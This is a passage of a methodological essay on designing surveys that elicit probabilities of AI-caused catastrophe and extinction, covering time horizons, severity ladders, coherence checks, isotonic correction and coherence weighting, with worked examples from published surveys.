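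The best public evidence on human extinction from AI over two time horizons is a poll of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities (2023). An estimated 9% of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The longer period clearly drew higher answers, but these figures are shares of people who chose certain words, so we can't calculate a hazard rate from them. A person who answered "slightly likely" both times might have meant 1% and then 8%, or might not have noticed that the period had changed.

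### Showing respondents their yearly risk

Someone who gives a 5% risk by 2050 and 5% by 2100 may not realise that she has ruled out any risk between those dates. On a graph of cumulative probability, her answers form a flat line, which looks like a steady risk.

A survey can make this visible by converting her answers to yearly risks and showing them to her. After she enters 5% for both dates, the next page could read: "Your answers mean that the risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050, and zero from 2051 to 2100. Is that what you think?" A bar chart of the yearly risk in each period would show the same thing without any arithmetic, because the second period would have no bar.

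The page should offer "Yes, I think the danger will be over by then" as prominently as the option to revise. Otherwise it will push people who expect an early crisis towards a constant risk they don't believe in. It should also show the risk for the whole period next to the yearly figure. Someone who considers 5% by 2050 alarming may find 0.2% a year negligible and change the wrong number.

Converting hazards into cumulative probabilities is just as useful. If a respondent gives a 5% hazard for each of ten periods, the survey should show her that this implies a cumulative probability of about 40%, which may surprise her.

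The survey must save the original answers before it shows this page, because the revised ones no longer show whether she took the dates into account unprompted. If her curve falls, the yearly risk comes out negative, and the researcher needs a rule for whether to correct it. To test whether the display helps, the researcher could show it to a random half of respondents and show the other half only their original percentages, with the same invitation to revise. If both halves revise their flat answers equally often, the chance to reconsider was enough to prompt the revisions without the display.

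## How can a survey build a ladder of severity?

A severity ladder is a set of probabilities for increasingly severe outcomes by the same date, whereas a probability curve covers one outcome at several dates. For example, a respondent called Farid might think there is a 20% chance that AI will have killed at least a million people by the end of 2100, a 5% chance that it will have killed at least a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance that it will have killed everyone. A survey can collect these beliefs in three ways.

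| Method | What the survey asks | Farid's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "At least" questions | How likely is AI to kill at least a million people? At least a tenth of humanity? Everyone? | 20%, 5%, 1% |
| Shared points | Divide 100 points among four outcomes: under a million deaths; a million or more, but under a tenth of humanity; a tenth or more, but not everyone; everyone | 80, 15, 4, 1 |
| Conditional chain | How likely is AI to kill at least a million people? If it does, how likely is the total to be at least a tenth of humanity? If it is, how likely is the total to be everyone? | 20%, 25%, 20% |

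Adding up Farid's points, starting with the worst outcome, gives exceedance probabilities of 1% for everyone, 1 + 4 = 5% for at least a tenth, and 5 + 15 = 20% for at least a million. The conditional chain gives the same figures by multiplication: 25% of 20% is 5%, and 20% of 5% is 1%.

Only the "at least" questions can reveal an order violation, because only in those could Farid give extinction a higher probability than at least a million deaths. Assigning points to outcomes can't reveal one, because nobody can assign negative points, so adding another outcome never lowers the total. A chain can't reveal one either, because its links work like hazards.

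Shared points and chains can also make an unthinking respondent look sensitive to severity. If she writes 5% in every box, her estimates from the "at least" questions are the same at every severity, but multiplying her answers along the chain gives 5%, 0.25% and 0.0125%. If she gives each of the four outcomes 25 points, she implies 75%, 50% and 25%. The "at least" questions should therefore come first.

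The chain is still a useful follow-up because it lets people express a chance of 1 in 10,000 as 10%, 10% and 1%, without typing a tiny number. But errors multiply, so a respondent who doubles all three answers ends up with eight times the probability of extinction. Wording such as "Suppose AI has killed a million people" also suggests that the death toll has paused there, and some respondents will then estimate whether the disaster gets worse. Asking about the final death toll, as in the table, avoids this.

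### A million, a billion, everyone

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses for a ladder of this kind. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median chance they gave for each outcome before 2100. The last column here is calculated from those medians.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of "at least 1 billion" |
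|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

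Superintelligent AI is the only cause for which the median estimate was no lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. A general habit of ignoring the death toll doesn't explain this, because the participants' median for a natural pandemic fell by a factor of 1,200 from the lowest rung to the highest.

The equal medians could have a sensible explanation. A pandemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, while a superintelligent system able and willing to kill a billion people might have no reason to stop there. But people with no view could also have written 5% twice, and the medians alone don't show which explanation is right.

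Leaving out blank answers could also have produced the tie. Sandberg and Bostrom did this, and warn that some blanks may have meant zero. Suppose seven people answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10 and 20% for a billion deaths. For extinction, the first two leave the box blank because they think it impossible, and the others answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 10%. If the researcher drops the blanks, the median is 5% for both outcomes, but counting them as zeros lowers the extinction median to 2%. Surveys should require an answer on every rung or offer a "no opinion" box.

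### Two rungs in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same forecasters about two levels of AI disaster. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Karger and colleagues report these medians for 2100:

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
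|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The specialists' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction. But both groups' medians imply that about a fifth of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. As with the payments for listening to unpleasant noise, people can largely agree on the ratio between two answers while disagreeing widely about how large the answers should be.

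Both groups' medians clearly respond to severity, unlike those for the top two rungs in 2008. The size of the step doesn't explain the difference, because the death toll rose about sevenfold from a billion people to everyone in 2008, and tenfold from a tenth of people to everyone in the tournament. But the tournament's forecasters had months to compare the two questions, so their answers may differ from those they would have given to either question alone.

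### Choosing rungs and a period

Rungs work best when respondents would imagine each level of harm happening in a different way. An AI-designed virus might kill 20 million people, but killing everyone would require something that also reached remote islands and submarine crews. If respondents would imagine the same events behind two rungs, such as the deaths of 50% and 60% of humanity, equal answers are reasonable and comparing them is not a useful test of whether estimates respond to severity.

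The spacing of the rungs also affects how much estimates should drop between them. Going from a million deaths to a tenth of humanity multiplies the toll by about 800, while going from there to extinction multiplies it by only 10, so a researcher should expect a larger drop across the first step. For steps of similar size, she could use 1 million deaths, 20 million, 400 million and extinction. The lowest rung should be mild enough that most people give it more than zero, since someone who gives it 0% must also give 0% to every rung above it.

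Every rung also needs the same period for counting deaths. The 2008 survey asked about total deaths from superintelligent AI but only about deaths in the single biggest pandemic, so its rows aren't strictly comparable. With totals, small harms can add up to enough deaths for the lowest rung without any disaster. If faulty AI in cars and hospitals killed 15,000 people a year, the total would pass a million in 67 years. A researcher interested in sudden catastrophes can require the deaths to fall within five years, but must then apply the same limit to extinction, or the top rung won't nest within the one below.

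### Why permanent disempowerment needs its own ladder

The main extinction question for AI researchers also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The order rule depends on one event including another, regardless of how bad the events are. Disempowerment therefore can't be placed just below extinction on a ladder of deaths merely because many people consider it almost as bad.

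AI systems could take permanent control of the world's governments without killing a million people. They could also kill a tenth of humanity and then be defeated. Farid could therefore coherently give disempowerment 8% or 0.5%, because neither figure conflicts with his 20%, 5% and 1% for deaths. The combined event "extinction or permanent disempowerment" includes extinction, so he must give it at least 1%, but it could be more or less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

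Disempowerment can have a separate ladder, with rungs that differ in either how widespread it is or how long it lasts. For example, the survey could ask how likely it is that AI systems will control every national government against the wishes of most people, with separate questions for at least a year, at least ten years, and permanently. It should state whether human extinction counts as permanent disempowerment, because respondents will disagree about that.

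### A hundred points over five levels

The largest recent survey of this kind used shared points and put many types of harm on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

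The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk within their expertise, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years. They did this first for a future with no new measures against AI risk, and again for one in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

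| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
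| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

With no new measures, experts gave an average probability of 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4%) to catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. Eighteen of the 24 risks averaged 10% or more. Even with pragmatic measures, every risk stayed above 5%.

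In a comment on discrimination, one expert gave a complete set of points, with 70 for substantial harm and 30 for severe harm. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from MIT FutureTech, the research group that helped run the study, gives an invented example with points on every level. The table converts both sets of points to exceedance probabilities.

| Harm at this level or worse | Expert on discrimination | Invented example (20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points) |
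|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100% | 80% |
| Substantial | 100% | 50% |
| Severe | 30% | 20% |
| Catastrophic | 0% | 5% |

The same addition works for the panel's average points, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but it would not work for medians.

Saeri and colleagues also report a mean severity for each risk, calculated by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its level's points. The mean equals 1 plus the sum of the four exceedance probabilities, which for the invented example is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 2.55. For dangerous capabilities the mean severity was 3.49, so the four exceedance probabilities add up to 2.49. The probability of catastrophic harm was 0.215, so the other three add up to 2.275. None of them can exceed 1, and none can exceed the probability for a less severe level. The panel's probability of substantial harm or worse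 was therefore at least 64%, and its probability of severe harm or worse was between 27% and 76%.

That wide range is a reason to report exceedance probabilities instead of mean severity. Dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had a mean severity of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophic harm were 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0%. The mean also treats every step between levels as equal, though the levels run from no deaths to 99 and then to a million.

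### What counts as catastrophic?

It would be wrong to read the 21.5% as the chance that dangerous AI capabilities kill a million people. According to MIT FutureTech, the instructions told experts to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. The figure is therefore the chance that at least one of the ten areas of harm reaches its catastrophic level. If the areas were independent, a chance of only 2.4% in each would be enough:

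1 − (1 − 0.024)^10 ≈ 21.6%

Real harms tend to occur together, so the individual chances were probably higher than that. But nobody can work out the chance of a million deaths from the published average.

The thresholds also differ greatly in severity. US government agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so they would treat a $100 billion loss as comparable to at most 10,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch in the other direction, suggesting that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think fixing this would take a separate Delphi study to agree on a scale.

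The financial scale also has a gap, because losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't belong to any level. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but people who tried out the survey thought this was too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged. One expert asked where a loss in the gap belonged. Someone who thinks a $50 billion loss has a 40% chance could put those 40 points on either "severe" or "catastrophic", so her stated probability of catastrophe could differ by 40 points with no difference in her beliefs. The team decided that adding a sixth level would demand too much of respondents. "At least" questions avoid the gap because each needs only one threshold.

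Even the higher threshold may be too low for the word "catastrophic". Several experts wrote that scams or cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year. They treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for a year, which could happen in a future that is good overall. If the threshold is read this way, catastrophic harm is close to certain for some risks, and a 10% chance of it is surprisingly low.

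Experts had to decide for themselves what it means for AI to cause a harm. One asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, the formula may not have made them worse off. Another expert counted extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, even though people chose the war and the targets. A longer version of the note in the sample questionnaire could settle this: "Count deaths that an AI system causes directly, or that people cause by using AI as a weapon, even if they could have killed in another way."

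### How much of the difference do the definitions explain?

Saeri and colleagues mention their lower threshold when they compare the study with forecasting tournaments, where estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35%. The top of that range is about a sixtieth of 21.5%. The number of deaths alone probably can't explain the gap, since the 2008 median for superintelligent AI only halved when the threshold rose from a million deaths to a billion. The financial and political thresholds may explain much more of it.

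The choice of average also matters, because the Delphi figure is a mean and the tournament figures are medians. If four-fifths of a panel answered 5% and the rest answered 87.5%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

They also warn that the experts specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, that volunteers for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that experts rated only the fields they knew, where they may be most concerned. Small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%. The results don't show how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks turns out catastrophic, because the experts weren't asked this and the risks overlap.

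### The pull of an even split

Dividing points among five levels can itself affect the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category they are given. They suggest that people start from an even split and adjust it too little. The bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

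A simple formula describes the effect:

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / number of categories

Here w is the weight of the even split. With five levels, the even split pulls each estimate towards 20%. If w is a quarter, an expert who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance reports 5.75%, and one who believes it is impossible reports 5%.

That is a serious problem for the finding that every risk has more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, because a modest pull could produce estimates above 5% from beliefs close to zero. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities is much less affected. If w is a quarter, it corresponds to a belief of 22%, so the pull would have lowered it slightly.

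The experts did not all divide their points evenly, even though the average was so close to 20%. An even split would give a mean severity of 3.0, and the panel's mean was 3.49. Some experts put no points on certain levels, so the tendency toward an even split can't have been equally strong for everyone.

"At least" questions and conditional chains may have a pull of their own. Each question offers two possibilities, that the event happens or that it doesn't, so an even split would be 50%. The next table applies the formula to Farid's beliefs, with w again a quarter:

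| | At least 1 million dead | At least a tenth of humanity | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Farid believes | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Shared points, four outcomes | 34% | 16% | 7% |
| "At least" questions | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Conditional chain | 28% | 9% | 2% |

Farid's answer for extinction is 2%, 7% or 13% depending on the method, even though his belief and his bias stay the same. His "at least" answers also change least with severity, although his beliefs do change with it. In practice the pull toward 50% in "at least" answers must usually be much weaker, because someone with a w of 0.25 could never answer below 12.5%, and the median for extinction in large surveys is often 5%. The weight could still differ between methods, so a survey should measure it.

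### Varying the number of levels

A survey can easily measure this pull by randomly varying how many levels people see. Half the respondents could divide their points among five levels, with "more than a million deaths" as the highest. The other half would see the same four lower levels, but with the highest split into three: a million to 100 million deaths, more than 100 million but not everyone, and everyone. Without this pull, the total for more than a million deaths should be the same in both groups.

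If people lean towards an even split, the total will be higher in the second group, where three of the seven levels count towards it. Suppose the averages are 12.5% with five levels and 18.2% with seven. An even split would give 20% and 42.9%, so the weight is:

w = (18.2 − 12.5) / (42.9 − 20) ≈ 0.25

The researcher can then estimate what respondents believe by removing the pull from the first average: (12.5 − 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 10%. This assumes that w is the same in both groups and that naming extinction doesn't make people think of dangers they had overlooked, which would be a better reason than the pull for a higher total. Sandberg and Bostrom listed a related effect, unpacking bias, among the likely distortions in their survey. People tend to give an event a higher probability when they see it broken down into parts. To separate the two explanations, the researcher could show a third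 group full descriptions of the three highest levels but ask for a single number covering all three.

An expert panel may be too small to make this comparison for one risk at a time. The interval around the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, if all 120 people who listed that risk among their areas of expertise rated it. Detecting a gap of 5.7 points would then take roughly 340 people per version. But the experts in that study covered about eight of the 24 risks on average, so a similar panel could pool the comparison across all of them.

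## Should a survey force coherent answers or let incoherent ones show?

Suppose a respondent enters 8% for extinction by 2050 and then 5% for extinction by 2100. The survey software can accept both numbers, refuse the 5%, or point out the conflict and invite the respondent to change them. The researcher can also correct the numbers after the survey.

| Policy | What the data would show for Hana | What it reveals | What it destroys |
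|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 8%, 5% | How many people break the order rule, and by how much | Nothing, but slips stay in the data |
| Warn and invite revision | Whatever she decides | What she says once she has noticed the conflict | Her first answers, unless the software saves them |
| Block | Probably 8%, 8% | A usable curve for everyone | Her 5%, and any count of violations |
| Correct afterwards | 6.5%, 6.5% | The coherent answers closest to hers | Nothing, if the researcher publishes the originals too |

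Blocking removes reversals, but it still allows flat answers and probably creates some. If the box for 2100 rejects anything below 8%, the quickest way to continue is to type 8. If the survey had asked about 2100 first, the box for 2050 would have rejected anything above 5%, and Hana would probably have typed 5. The data could show her giving 8% for both dates or 5% for both, depending only on the order of the questions.

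Survey software that blocks reversals also hides how many people would have made them, so a lack of reversals in the published data is not evidence that respondents are coherent.

Blocking incoherent answers catches typing errors, such as 50 for 5, while the respondent can still correct them. It suits a survey meant only to collect forecasts, but it is a bad choice for one meant to test whether forecasts respond to severity and horizon.

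### What economists do

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades because they often ask people for several points on one probability curve. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, describe a 1993 US telephone survey in which interviewers asked for the percent chance that the household's income over the next year would be below each of four rising amounts. An income below $30,000 is also below $40,000, so the probabilities should never fall as the amounts rise. Whenever a probability did fall, the interviewer told the respondent.

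Dominitz and Manski say the warning kept every sequence of answers coherent, so it worked much like a block. They don't report how many people needed the warning or which number those people changed, so the published paper omits evidence the survey must have produced about how often people break the order rule.

Flat answers survived, with 52 of the 489 people who answered these questions giving the same probability for all four amounts. Most had a sensible reason, because 22 were certain that their income would be below even the lowest amount and 15 saw no chance that it would be below any of them. The other 15, about 3% of the sample, repeated a number between 0 and 100. These answers are odd because the software had picked the four amounts to suit the range of incomes each person thought possible. Someone who said 50% for $30,000, $35,000, $40,000 and $50,000 implied a 50% chance that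 her income would be under $30,000, a 50% chance that it would be at least $50,000, and no chance of anything in between.

Dominitz and Manski left out all 52 because they couldn't fit a curve to flat answers. That was reasonable in a study of income, but doing the same in an AI survey would exclude the people researchers most need to understand.

Delavande and Rohwedder (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities in Internet Surveys*, used a format that needs no warnings about totals. Respondents expressed their expectations about Social Security, the US state pension, by placing 20 balls in seven bins. Each ball is worth 5%, so the shares always add up to 100%. As with shared points on a severity ladder, no one can break the order rule, so there is no error rate to report. The format would also be far too coarse for extinction risk, because the smallest answer above zero is 5%.

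### Correcting 10%, 6% and 20%

The standard way to correct a falling curve is isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of answers that never falls. "Closest" means that the squares of the changes add up to as little as possible. Take a respondent who gives 10% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 20% by 2100:

1. The answer falls from 10% to 6%, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 8%.
2. The next answer, 20%, is higher than 8%, so it stays.

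The corrected answers are 8, 8 and 20%. The squared changes add up to 2² + 2² = 8, whereas raising the 6 to 10 or lowering the 10 to 6 would give 16.

The correction has created a flat stretch from 2030 to 2050, although the respondent never said that the risk would pause for twenty years. Correcting a reversal always produces a tie, because a tie is the smallest change that removes it. Anyone who counts flat answers after the correction will therefore mistake order violations for insensitivity. The correction can also erase a valid increase, such as the rise from 6% to 7% in the answers 10%, 6% and 7%. Averaging the first two gives 8%, which is higher than 7%, so the procedure averages all three and returns 7.7% for every date.

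Correction can also make a group look sensitive to the horizon when it isn't. Imagine that everyone believes the risk is the same by 2050 and by 2100, and that each answer has a typical random error of 3 points. Half the pairs come out ordered and half reversed, so the average difference is zero. After the correction, the reversed pairs are ties but the ordered ones keep their gaps. The average answer for 2100 is now higher than the average for 2050 by:

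3 × √2 × 0.399 ≈ 1.7 points

Blocking incoherent answers would produce the same 1.7 points if people typed the nearest number that the box accepts. A shift of that size is about as large as the differences that AI surveys are designed to detect, so researchers should test sensitivity only on uncorrected answers.

One merit of correction is that moving a person's answers to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to improve accuracy for rules as simple as this one, as *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) explains. The table gives the total squared error of the answers for 2030 and 2050, with percentages written as decimals (10% as 0.10).

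| When AI kills everyone | Error of 10% and 6% | Error of 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |
| From 2031 to 2050 | 0.8936 | 0.8528 |
| After 2050, or never | 0.0136 | 0.0128 |

The corrected answers get a better total score whatever happens, so we know they are more accurate overall before we see the outcome. But the gain is tiny unless extinction happens between the two dates, and a single answer can still get worse. If extinction has not happened by 2050, for example, raising the 2050 answer from 6% to 8% made it less accurate.

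Correction helps more when people's errors all go in the same direction. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated how likely a stranger was to belong to each of four tribes. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% among analysts who used their own methods and 177% among those trained in a standard technique. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to total 100% cut the average error by about 35%, but a reversed pair of dates contains no such overestimate to remove.

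### Showing people their own contradictions

A researcher can ask Hana which of her two numbers she would give up, since no formula can determine it. Economists have run similar experiments, though with choices between gambles instead of probability estimates.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices offered the same gambles in different words, for example once as two chances in a row and once with the combined odds. When a student chose differently between two versions, the software showed her both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either choice, both or neither. As a placebo, the software also showed students many pairs that were already consistent.

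The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistencies into consistent answers, but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. The share of possible inconsistencies that they committed fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, although some of the first session's improvement had worn off between sessions.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, such as "if I prefer A to B and B to C, I prefer A to C". Participants accepted rules like this about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries for real money and saw each case where a choice broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choice or reject the rule. They changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict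 as it was in 37%.

If survey respondents behave similarly, they will correct perhaps half of the violations they are warned about. Eliminating the rest would require forcing people to change answers they chose to keep after seeing the conflict.

### Belief or obedience?

People might revise their answers because they see that they made a mistake, or because a screen implied that they should. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments in this field all involve "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'".

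Students who revised a choice in the Cornell experiment mostly said that they had made a mistake (45.7%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38.4%). Only about 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people trying to please an experimenter may not say so. The placebo shows that students don't change their choices just because they get the chance, but they might still change them whenever they are told that two choices conflict.

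As a check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered deliberately bad rules, such as "if I prefer A to B and B to C, I prefer C to A". Few people accepted these, but those who did and then broke them changed their choices to fit the bad rule in 20% of cases. Some of the 47% for sensible rules is therefore probably obedience too. In a follow-up with 500 people online, which tested one sensible rule and its opposite, people changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases for each rule.

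Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and found that people clearly favoured the sensible version of only two of the six rules. Stochastic dominance, probably the closest of the six to the order rule, was not one of them. It requires people to choose the lottery with the better chance of winning more than any given amount. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures, people changed their choices to fit this rule in 29% of 194 violations, and to fit its opposite in 44% of violations, though there were only 16 of those. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the two rules that had held up. On average, people fixed 21% of their violations of the sensible rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, a real difference but a much smaller one than in the laboratory.

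They suggest that people fail to correct violations of complicated rules because they can't see the violations, even when someone points them out. If so, respondents should correct reversed answers about two dates more readily than reversed answers to two differently worded questions.

If revising brings people closer to what they really want, the Cornell students' revised choices in the two sessions should agree more than their first choices did. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2%. Some students saw different sums of money in the second session, which gave them a reason to choose differently, but even among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Inconsistency within a session fell by almost two-thirds, while disagreement between sessions fell by between an eighth and a fifth. Benjamin and colleagues take the rise in agreement as a sign that revised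 choices are closer to people's true preferences. That seems fair, but the figures suggest that the students mostly became more consistent within a session, much like people who set consistent prices around an arbitrary starting figure.

Respondents simply obeying a warning is less of a concern for the order rule than for rules about preferences, which a person can reasonably reject. If Hana changes her answers because of the warning, she is right to do so, but the rule doesn't determine what her new answers should be. She could settle on 8% and 8%, 5% and 5%, or 5% and 9%, and her choice may reflect what she believes or just which change takes the fewest keystrokes.

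A survey could measure how often respondents revise their answers just because they are invited to. It would ask for two probabilities that the order rule doesn't cover, such as AI killing everyone by 2100 and AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, where either can be higher without incoherence. Respondents who gave the first a higher probability would see both numbers and a neutral invitation to change them. If they revised these pairs as often as pairs that broke the rule, the invitation itself would be causing most of the revisions.

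### Are coherent people more accurate?

Letting incoherent answers show would also allow a researcher to give coherent respondents more weight, which would help if they make better forecasts. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that correcting incoherent answers and weighting respondents by coherence improved on a simple average by up to 30%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also reports an improvement, based on nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election.

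One common formula for the weights is:

weight = e^(−β × incoherence)

Incoherence here is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set. A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1, and the researcher chooses β to set how quickly the weight falls as incoherence increases. Making Hana's answers of 8% and 5% coherent moves each by 1.5 percentage points, a distance of 0.021. Her weight is 0.81 if β is 10 and 0.12 if β is 100.

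Collins and colleagues tested several weighting formulas on two sets of data. In the first, 58 students judged how likely statements on 60 general-knowledge topics were to be true, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The formulas reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. In the second, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about turtles on an imaginary island, and the formulas reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures come from the best of many combinations of formula, β and group size.

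With the general-knowledge questions, weighting worked better when other topics separated the related statements. People who see the statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landings. When the statements are far apart, the people whose numbers add up tend to be those who know the answer. A survey that warns or blocks respondents whose numbers don't add up would lose this information.

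Coherence and accuracy aren't always linked. Collins and colleagues note that early studies found no consistent correlation, but think those studies were too small to detect one. In the general-knowledge data, a person's coherence on other topics was also a poor predictor of their accuracy on a given topic. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) are more hopeful about measuring coherence as a general skill, and have developed a questionnaire to do so.

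There are several reasons to doubt that these findings apply to AI extinction. Collins and colleagues think coherence goes with accuracy for two reasons. Some people know the answer, and correct answers are coherent by definition. In other tasks, such as the one about turtles, people can use the rules of probability to calculate the answer from the information given. Nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction or can calculate the answer from agreed facts.

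Flat answers are a second problem. Four people in the turtle experiment answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent. The formula gave them full weight even though their average error was about 25 points, and under the harshest weighting this made large groups less accurate than medium-sized ones. In an AI survey, someone who types 5% in every box would get more weight than Hana, even though Hana may have thought harder about the dates.

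Weighting would also tend to lower the group's estimate for no good reason. Suppose one respondent answers 1.2% for the earlier date and 1% for the later one, and another answers 48% and 40%. Both earlier answers are a fifth too high relative to the later ones. With β at 10, the first respondent gets a weight of 0.99 and the second gets 0.57, because the same relative error is more percentage points when the answers are high.

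Collins and colleagues could compare formulas because they knew the right answers. The best value of β differed between their two tasks, and an AI survey has no known answers to use in choosing one. Researchers could reasonably report whether coherent and incoherent respondents gave different estimates, but they shouldn't treat the coherent group's figure as better.

### Free answers first, revised answers second

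A survey can collect answers without requiring them to be coherent, let respondents revise them for coherence, and publish both sets.

The sample questionnaire already works as the first stage, since it accepts any percentage and doesn't let people go back. After all the other AI questions, the second stage shows each respondent one nested pair of their answers: "You put the chance that AI will have killed everyone at 8% by the end of 2050 and at 5% by the end of 2100. Would you like to change either number, or keep both?" People whose answers were in order should see a page like this too, so that it doesn't signal an error.

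The researcher can learn more by varying the page at random. A third of respondents could see only their two numbers. Another third could also see the sentence "Anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100", and the extra revisions in this group would show the effect of stating the rule. The last third would answer both questions again without seeing their first numbers. This group is necessary because many reversals are accidents that respondents wouldn't repeat, even without a warning.

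The main result would be a table like this one, with invented figures for 1,000 people who saw their answers to a pair of questions about 2050 and 2100:

| First answers | Ordered after revision | Flat after revision | Reversed after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 440 | 8 | 2 | 450 |
| Flat | 60 | 338 | 2 | 400 |
| Reversed | 50 | 70 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 550 | 416 | 34 | 1,000 |

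Readers who saw only the revised answers would conclude that 3% of people were incoherent and 42% gave flat answers. They wouldn't know that 15% had started with a reversal, or that 70 of the 416 flat pairs were repairs. If the researcher needs a coherent curve from the 34 people whose revised answers are reversed, she can apply isotonic regression and publish the result in a separate column, labelled as her correction.

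A claim that estimates respond to the time horizon should rest on the free answers. If the median for 2100 differs between the free and constrained answers, reporting only one hides how much the question procedure matters.

Showing people one or two pairs of conflicting answers, rather than every pair, is probably enough. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last. Chance could explain that difference, but in a version of the experiment with more revisions to make, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which suggests fatigue.

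## How could a survey tell whether a flat answer expresses worry?

Someone who gives the same probability of extinction by 2050 and by 2100 may be expressing worry as a percentage. She may also have written down a stock figure, rounded two different estimates to the same number, or concluded that the danger will be over by 2050. To show that her answer expresses worry, a researcher needs predictions that hold only if worry sets the number.

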